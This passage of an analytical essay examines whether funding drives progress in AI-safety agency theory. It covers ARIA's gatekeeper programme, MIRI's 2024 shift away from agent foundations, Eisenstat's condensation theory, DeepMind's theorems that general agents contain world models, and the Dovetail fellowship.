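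The opposing argument is that a gatekeeper makes most of agency theory unnecessary. Checking a certificate doesn't require knowing what the controller wants or believes, or whether it is an agent. The corridor robot's controller is two lines of arithmetic, and the proof would be the same if a superhuman mind had written them. Agency theory tries to explain how an agent could learn a world model, but here people supply it. The 2026 goal is even further from agency theory, because a verified firewall has no goals or beliefs that anyone needs to understand.

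The second case is stronger for the programme as a whole. Going by their titles, only the projects of Kosoy and Rosas are clearly about how an agent learns or models its world, although several others study uncertainty in ways an agency theorist might use. If those two received average first-year grants, they got about £320,000 in total, or roughly half of one per cent of £59 million. Counting every theory project as agency theory raises the share only to about 9%, so citing the full £59 million as new money for the field overstates the amount by a factor of at least ten. The programme's success or failure will be some evidence of whether funding can produce mathematics for safety, but very little evidence of whether agency theory was underfunded.

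### What can be known by the end of 2027

The cybersecurity projects should give the clearest evidence, since they have fixed dates and opponents. A team that started in September 2026 can complete about eight cycles before the end of November 2027, while one that joins with ten months left can complete about five. The Red Team gets only one week per cycle to attack all the systems, though it can watch them being built. If a system survives that week, that is moderate evidence that it is secure. If an attack succeeds, the Blue Team could learn whether it exploited a gap in the specification or an assumption in the proof.

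ARIA will also learn how much labour and computing verification now takes. It expects each Blue Team to have two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. If such a team verified something the size of seL4 in a few months, it would have used far less labour than the 27 person-years seL4 took. Most of that improvement would probably come from the AI models, which anyone can rent. Measuring what ARIA's money added would require comparing its teams with others that had the same models but no grant.

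The language definition could also appear before the programme ends. Its existence would be easy to confirm, but its value would depend on whether people outside the programme choose to write models in it. ARIA expects the most important applications to come after 2027. It will also take until around 2029 to tell whether ARIA's mathematicians have stayed with these problems, because in biomedicine the effect of targeted grants faded after four to five years.

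The gatekeeper will probably remain untested. Some first-phase projects may produce certified controllers for simplified problems, but ARIA has cancelled the round meant to apply the idea in real industries. A verified firewall can show that AI-written proofs hold up against attackers, but not that people can write a world model good enough to keep a powerful AI system safe outside a computer.

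## Agency-theory results produced without the new funding

Judging the funded programmes requires comparing them with work that received none of the new money. Suppose a funded group goes from one solid result a year to three, while similar theorists without the new money go from one to two. The grant then probably accounts for only one of the two extra results. If the other theorists had also gone to three, the funded group's record would not support the underinvestment explanation.

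The closest available comparisons are the theorists MIRI stopped paying in 2024, a salaried team at Google DeepMind that proved theorems about agents, and Alex Altair's small group, Dovetail, in its first months.

### MIRI stops paying for theory

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017, when MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that policy and public communication now came first. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. It still intended to support some technical research, but soon afterwards it announced that the agent-foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently.

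A lack of money does not seem to have forced this decision. According to an automatic forum summary of MIRI's end-of-year update (2024), MIRI had enough reserves for about two years of spending.

Losing a salary slowed at least one theorist down, which gives the underinvestment explanation some support. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. MIRI's decision process, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. It was also a bad time to look for funding, if the donor's account in *Why I funded PIBBSS* is right that large AI safety funders were moving away from agent foundations.

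The work continued. Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and four co-authors wrote a paper on factored space models, an alternative to causal graphs. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists the paper among that agenda's outputs. Eisenstat, who had also done research at MIRI, published his theory of condensation in 2025. Demski reviewed it that November and developed some of its ideas in *Condensation and relevance* in January 2026. It is mostly unclear who has paid them since they left.

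### Condensation

Condensation and natural latents both address when two minds must divide the world into the same concepts. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) illustrates the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to fetch as little text as possible, so differential equations should go in one notebook tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject's notebook had its own copy, a visitor who asked about both would get the same material twice.

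In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latent variables. The latent Y_A contributes to exactly the variables in the set A, and the latents that contribute to Xᵢ must together determine it. For a set of questions Q, the cost is what Eisenstat calls the conditioned score:

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose sets contain A and something more)

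The sum runs over every A that overlaps Q. The entropies are conditional because anyone who fetches Y_A also fetches the latents with larger sets, and can use them to read Y_A. The score is at least the joint entropy of the answers, since the fetched latents determine them. A condensation is perfect if the score equals that joint entropy for every Q.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. If the topic is animals, each of three words is independently "cat" or "dog". If it is tools, each is independently "hammer" or "saw". The table shows the score in bits for several ways of organizing this information.

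| Filing | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One topic latent for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One topic latent for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Putting everything in one latent meets the goal of ordinary compression, because 4 bits is the shortest complete record. But someone who wants to know one word then has to read twice as much as necessary. A reader of Demski's review worried that the best solution might always be one notebook per question, which would make this a poor theory of concepts. The table shows that separate notebooks are no longer the best solution once someone asks about two words at once.

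Eisenstat's main theorem concerns how far two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree. Suppose Alice has one and Bob has the other. For any set A, Alice's latents for A and all sets containing it together determine Bob's latents for those sets, and vice versa. Single latents need not match. For example, Alice might record whether a word comes first or second in its topic's list, while Bob records whether it is one of cat and saw or one of dog and hammer. Each needs the topic as well as their own record to work out the other's.

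The proof for two variables is essentially Wentworth and Lorell's pipe argument for natural latents, because in a perfect condensation each variable alone determines the shared latent.

Some variables have no perfect condensation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, fair random bits, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Any two of these bits are independent, so no two share any information. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits. Demski also points out that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible.

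Eisenstat proved a more general theorem for imperfect condensations, which allows information to leak into neighbouring latents. In that case, a somewhat wider collection of Bob's latents nearly determines Alice's. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the requirement that any single observation reveals the shared latents, since some latents, such as the bias of a die, take many observations to learn. If latents with different roles also contribute to clearly different sets of variables, Alice's and Bob's latents should match one to one. Eisenstat says theorems like this can be proved, but the post gives neither a precise statement nor a proof.

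One of Eisenstat's examples shows how agreement can be weaker and still useful. Alice summarises a random walk by its position near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Bob does the same with different points. None of their records match, but each of Alice's can be estimated well from a few of Bob's. Eisenstat does not know whether a theory could guarantee stronger agreement in this case.

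Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, related the two theories. A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a condensation has a latent for every group of observations, including one for what is specific to each observation. Any natural latent gives a simple condensation with at most double the error. A good condensation gives a natural latent for every group of observations, but usually a weaker kind that takes all but one of the observations to recover. The standard kind, which takes just one observation to recover, appears when smaller groups within the group share almost nothing extra. Condensation is therefore the more general theory, and it suits hierarchical concepts.

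Kirchner made the first known attempt to calculate the score for concepts taken from language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On the openings of children's stories, it also beat principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. It did worse than principal component analysis on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because it used each of its few features for a single word. These results suggest that the score reflects how well a method suits its data. But Kirchner did not test whether two good representations end up with the same concepts, which is what the theorem is about.

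Eisenstat is the paper's only author. There seems to be no public record of how long he took or who paid him, and he may have begun while MIRI still employed him. Gillen and Chiang wrote their summary at a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, which supports mathematical work on alignment. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, by an Iliad fellow, later connected Eisenstat's newer conditions with the original score. Even if no grant paid for the theory's discovery, grants therefore helped other people take it up.

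### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

A long-standing idea in control theory is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. People usually support it with the good regulator theorem of 1970. But as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller acts deterministically, so a controller that does the same thing in every situation could qualify. The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, proved a result much closer to the original idea.

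The result assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and a goal may offer a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. The result does not depend on assumptions about the agent's training, its design or the rationality of its beliefs.

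Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives a method for calculating it. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. An agent is told to pull the lever 100 times, and it can meet its goal in either of two ways, by having the door open at most r times or by having it open more than r times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it is in effect betting on one of the two outcomes, and its actions show which one.

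A perfect agent bets on "more than r" up to r = 69 and on "at most r" from r = 70, so anyone who sees it switch can infer that the chance is about 70%. An agent with δ = 0.5 only has to succeed half as often as a perfect one, but it can meet that standard with a wrong bet only when r is between 68 and 71. Its switching point is therefore still within about two percentage points of the true chance. If each pull counts as two sub-goals, one for the outcome and one for returning to the lever, the formula gives an error bound of about 6.5 points, which is fairly loose here.

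The guarantee is weak for rare events. With the same depth and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for an event with a 1% chance is also about 1%, so the agent could act as if the event never happens. This is an important gap for safety because many disasters are rare.

A second theorem concerns agents that pursue goals only for the next step. Such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it needs to know which action is best but not by how much. World models become necessary only when goals take several steps.

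Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the first theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n. Even that world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the method needs a separate series of bets for each. A practical version would need a much more efficient procedure, which Richens and colleagues leave to future work.

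One can object that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, since an agent that bets correctly on how often a door opens must have that information somewhere. Richens and colleagues can reply that the proof uses only about n simple goals for each probability, and that their theorem on short-term goals shows that some kinds of competence give no information about those probabilities. They also concede that they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, or that the agent knows what the model contains in any deeper sense.

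Another worry is what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that people can see any policy as implicitly containing one. If every policy did, the theorem would be trivial. Richens and colleagues avoid this by requiring a world model to estimate the true probabilities with a known maximum error. This requirement also distinguishes their result from Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives beliefs from consistent preferences but does not show that those beliefs are true.

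They acknowledged that their proof covers only fully observed worlds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026) removes this restriction. Their theorem also does not cover causal knowledge. If two quantities always change together, an agent can reach its goals without knowing which one drives the other. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent does need this knowledge if it adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. An agent therefore needs a richer model to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals.

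These theorems are results in agency theory, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the 2025 paper. They don't address some of the field's older problems. They assume that the agent is outside the world it models, and that the person questioning it already divides the world into the same states as it does. Natural latents and condensation try to explain that shared division. Google DeepMind employed the authors, but how much time they spent on the work is not public.

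### Half a researcher-year at Dovetail

In September 2024 Altair advertised for a collaborator in *Work with me on agent foundations*, using a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. According to his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), the grant was $60,000 and fourteen people applied, of whom he took three, plus someone from an earlier project. By mid-February he had paid the four fellows about $24,000 at $25 an hour, for roughly 1,000 hours of work, or half a researcher-year.

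The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They wrote no papers because Altair did not think they had found enough to fill one. He estimates that newcomers need about three months to learn the background. The fellowship was originally three months long, and he extended it by four.

Altair was impressed by the applicants and wished he had more money for them, which supports the underinvestment explanation. But he turned some away because their mathematics was too weak, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. More grants would not have solved either problem without more senior theorists as supervisors.

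Altair's group and the DeepMind team were interested in some of the same questions. Altair tried to hire contractors to write a proof of the good regulator theorem in Lean, but gave up because it looked too expensive. A few months later, Richens and colleagues published a stronger theorem. Experienced researchers with secure jobs probably had a large advantage over part-time beginners, and one $60,000 grant could not have made up for it.

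Dovetail received a grant from ARIA in 2025, so it was no longer a case without new funding. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (Dovetail, 2025) describes a plan for Altair and Alfred Harwood to lead four to six others, some for up to a year. Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then produced partial results on natural latents, and a fellow began extending the DeepMind theorems. This is more than the group produced in its first months. But the fellows also had longer to work, and Harwood now shared the leadership, so the grant's effect is hard to separate from Harwood's.

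### Why these cases flatter unfunded work

Condensation and the world-model theorems attracted attention because they succeeded. Theorists who lost their income and took other jobs have no papers to compare. MIRI had about ten full-time equivalents in agent foundations, but the work described here since 2024 comes from three former staff, two of whom had a large part in it. An average over all ten would look worse. Dovetail helps correct for this selection because Altair reported on it whether or not it had produced anything.

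Someone still paid for all of this work. MIRI had supported its theorists for years before 2024, and their later publications presumably drew on what they learned there. A salary at Google DeepMind is also investment, though the underinvestment explanation usually refers to charitable or public money. The world-model theorems therefore count against the claim that progress had to wait for new grants, but they are compatible with the broader claim that progress depends on someone paying capable people to work on these problems.
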